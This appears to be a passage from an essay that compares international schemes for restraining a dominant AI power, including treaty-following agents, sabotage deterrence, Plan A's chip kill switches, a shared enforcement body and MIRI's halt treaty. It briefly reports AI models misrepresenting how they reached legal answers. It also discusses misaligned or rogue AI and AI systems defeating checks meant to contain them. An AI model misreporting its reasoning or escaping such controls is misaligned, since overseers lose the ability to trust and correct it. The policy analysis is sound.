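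The proposal addresses the commitment problem directly. If the leading state's economy and army run on treaty-following agents, the state would have to get those agents to act against their design to break a promise to share the benefits of AI.

Nobody knows how to guarantee that they wouldn't. The paper describes experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, in which AI models correctly explained how to establish a rule of customary international law. But when the researchers pressed them on how they had reached their answers, the models turned out to have done a general literature search instead, drawing on unsuitable sources such as reports by non-profits. An agent's written legal reasoning is therefore poor evidence of how it reaches decisions. A government might also keep a few agents that don't follow the treaty in some other department, so its rival would need to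 keep checking all of the government's agents.

### Threats against data centres

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a regime they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states threaten to sabotage any rival project that could give its owner dominance. This could range from covert interference with a training run to missile strikes on data centres. They think AI superpowers are already in this position, because such projects are relatively easy to disrupt. To make the regime more stable, they want states to announce in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

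The threat works only if the rival notices the project in time. Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that the proposal understates how hard this is. A state that watches for the wrong signs may miss a dangerous project or bomb a harmless one.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, describes a treaty with a similar vulnerability. The group calls it Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China forbid AI systems from rapidly improving AI, publish how they train their models, and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, auditing would make each side confident that at least 98.5% of the other's chips were at sites it could check. Each country would still regulate its own companies, and *Our response to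 Séb Krier on Plan A* stresses that the deal creates no global central planner.

If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the data centres the other has built since signing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, explains how in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Each country's chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the other country. In case someone hacks this mechanism, the United States would also build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China in one such as Canada, so that either could seize the other's machines without attacking its home territory.

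Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that if nobody uses these switches, runaway AI progress would be faster the later the deal breaks down. Plan A pauses software progress but lets the stock of chips grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes runaway AI progress about five times faster. At that rate, progress that would once have taken a year would take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040.

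A state might well decide not to carry out a threat to destroy its rival's data centres. If China discovers that the United States is cheating, it can destroy American data centres and lose its own in return, or it can keep its own and join the race. By 2040, China would have more than half as much computing power as the United States. Each country would also keep older chips in storage, beyond its rival's reach, and the United States would have a ten-to-one advantage in these. Carrying out the threat would therefore leave China much further behind and wreck its economy. Both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robot industries to prevent quick rebuilding.

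Kokotajlo replies that this drawback is deliberate, because nobody should destroy the world's computers over a tariff. A state would accept it only to stop something it feared more. He concedes that someone could bet that no state would act. Under a new president who strongly favours AI, for example, some American companies might say they now see a safe path to superintelligence, and other countries might doubt them but not be frightened enough to act. Kokotajlo thinks even this would be better than the present race, because the world would have had several more years to study the problem.

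There is also no agreed procedure for settling such disputes before they reach that point. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for mainly giving states better information about when to threaten each other. Countries ban a training method when a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", thinks it is unsafe. In a reply under that paper, one of the plan's authors invites better ideas and says that even muddling through case by case would be better than the status quo.

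Forethought suggests that, as the danger grows, highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without human approval. Nobody would then need the nerve to order the bombing, but this comes very close to building a joint enforcer. Forethought also suggests adding no more chips and letting software improve slowly, so that a breakdown would be less explosive. Kokotajlo finds this reasonable but worries that people can't uninvent an algorithm the way they can destroy a data centre.

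### Shared control and a halt

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy would divide the power to stop dangerous AI between states and a central body. The body would hold most of the world's advanced chips in a few remote facilities and could cut off any state that misused the chips. To stop the body, a minority of states, perhaps 30%, could together switch off the facilities, and as a last resort a single state could attack them with missiles.

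With ten equal members, any three could stop the central body, so a bad central body would need eight members on its side to be sure of staying in power. This protects well against abuse, but three members with a secret AI project of their own could also shut down everyone else's AI. The missiles are a check only while they work, and a body that develops the world's best AI is the most likely to find a defence against them.

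The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants to stop much earlier. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and would require monitoring of those above 10²². Any group of more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored site.

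The treaty also restricts research, because better algorithms would otherwise undermine the limits on chips. The computation needed for a given level of ability has been falling by about two thirds a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, too few to require reporting.

States would enforce the halt themselves. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), they could begin with sanctions and, as a last resort, carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. The treaty's council, which at first would include only the United States and China, would govern by unanimous consent and review any such attack. This arrangement could work well against a small country. But if the United States or China broke the treaty, it would be voting on its own punishment, and the other would have to decide whether to risk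 war with a great power.

### After one side has already won

All of these arrangements try to stop anyone from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They offer much less once somebody has one.

| Arrangement | What might still restrain the winner |
|---|---|
| Growth in step | Very little, since the winner can absorb or prevent retaliation |
| Treaty-following AI | Its own AI systems, if they still refuse to break the treaty |
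| Mutual Assured AI Malfunction | Very little, unless sabotage can still reach the AI behind its lead |
| Plan A | The kill switches, if it still depends on those chips and can't bypass the codes |
| Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy | The central body, if it is even stronger than the winner |
| MIRI's halt | Very little, since sanctions and force need a stronger coalition |

Much depends on how complete the victory is. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which overturns the nuclear balance, from a lesser dominance that leaves rivals' nuclear deterrents intact. A state with the lesser kind could win almost any conventional conflict, but its rivals could still make a total takeover ruinous. A monopoly would remove that deterrent, and might come from AI that finds every submarine and mobile launcher or from a missile defence that works.

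Something the winner depends on and cannot overrule can still check a monopoly. If treaty-following agents ran A's army and would never break the treaty, A's government would have no army with which to seize B's share, and it could not retrain the agents to help. The agents would then be an unchecked power too, so the relocation objection would also apply to them. They would still have an advantage over a single joint enforcer, because each state would have its own agents, which would serve it except by breaking the treaty, and a flaw in A's agents might not exist in B's.

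### Enforcer, balance or delay

The case for a joint enforcer is that the parties would otherwise have to maintain a balance of power indefinitely. Under every future government, they would have to stay roughly equal, see what the other is doing, and be willing to carry out terrible threats. If one side is going to win outright anyway, the balance will fail when the loser most needs it. An enforcer could act when a frightened president would not, and it could protect a party that had fallen hopelessly behind.

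Supporters of balance can answer that its failures are less final. Suppose a collapse returns the parties to the original gamble, worth 2, while a failed enforcer leaves each with 0.001 units, worth −3. Compared with the successful deal, a failed enforcer loses about four times as much value as a collapsed balance. An enforcer with the earlier 15% chance of being misaligned by the end of a century would then be no better than a balance with a 59% chance of collapsing in that time, or about 0.9% a year.

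If the balance's collapse starts a race with a 20% chance of disaster, as Forethought's worry about stored-up chips suggests it might, the chance of collapse can be no higher than 37%, or less than 0.5% a year. Nobody knows whether rival AI powers could keep the risk that low. The nuclear balance has lasted for about 80 years, but AI could shift power much faster than nuclear weapons did. According to a written summary of the Kokotajlo interview, Plan A or something like it has a 5% to 20% chance of happening, with about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

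Delay appeals to people who think neither option is good enough yet. Nobody can currently verify the goals of a system as capable as an enforcer would have to be. In the example, an enforcer with a 30% chance of leaving everyone with 0.001 units is worth 1.7, less than a gamble without that risk. If ten years of research reduced that chance to 10%, the enforcer would be worth 3.0.

Waiting can also reduce the combined gains from a deal, which Forethought shows are largest while the two sides are equally likely to win. The surplus left after giving each side enough to forgo the gamble is 9,800 units at even odds, 6,016 when one side has a 90% chance of winning, and 879 when it has a 99% chance. On average, this surplus shrinks as the sides learn who is ahead. That is a good argument against waiting while the race continues, but a much weaker one against halting the race, because the odds would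 then change more slowly while research on verification went on.

A halt would also mean the parties don't have to decide the distant future before they understand it. Forethought points to Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth and most sold them almost at once for trivial sums. Governments dividing the resources of space could make a similar mistake.

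But someone has to enforce the halt, and the parties may agree to it too late. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have run about 100 war games on the future of AI. In a fair number of them, the United States and China agreed to shut AI down, though usually after a superintelligent system had gone rogue. MIRI's draft concedes that a halt might not last as long as necessary. Leaders could suspect a covert project and have to decide whether to keep waiting or to abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.
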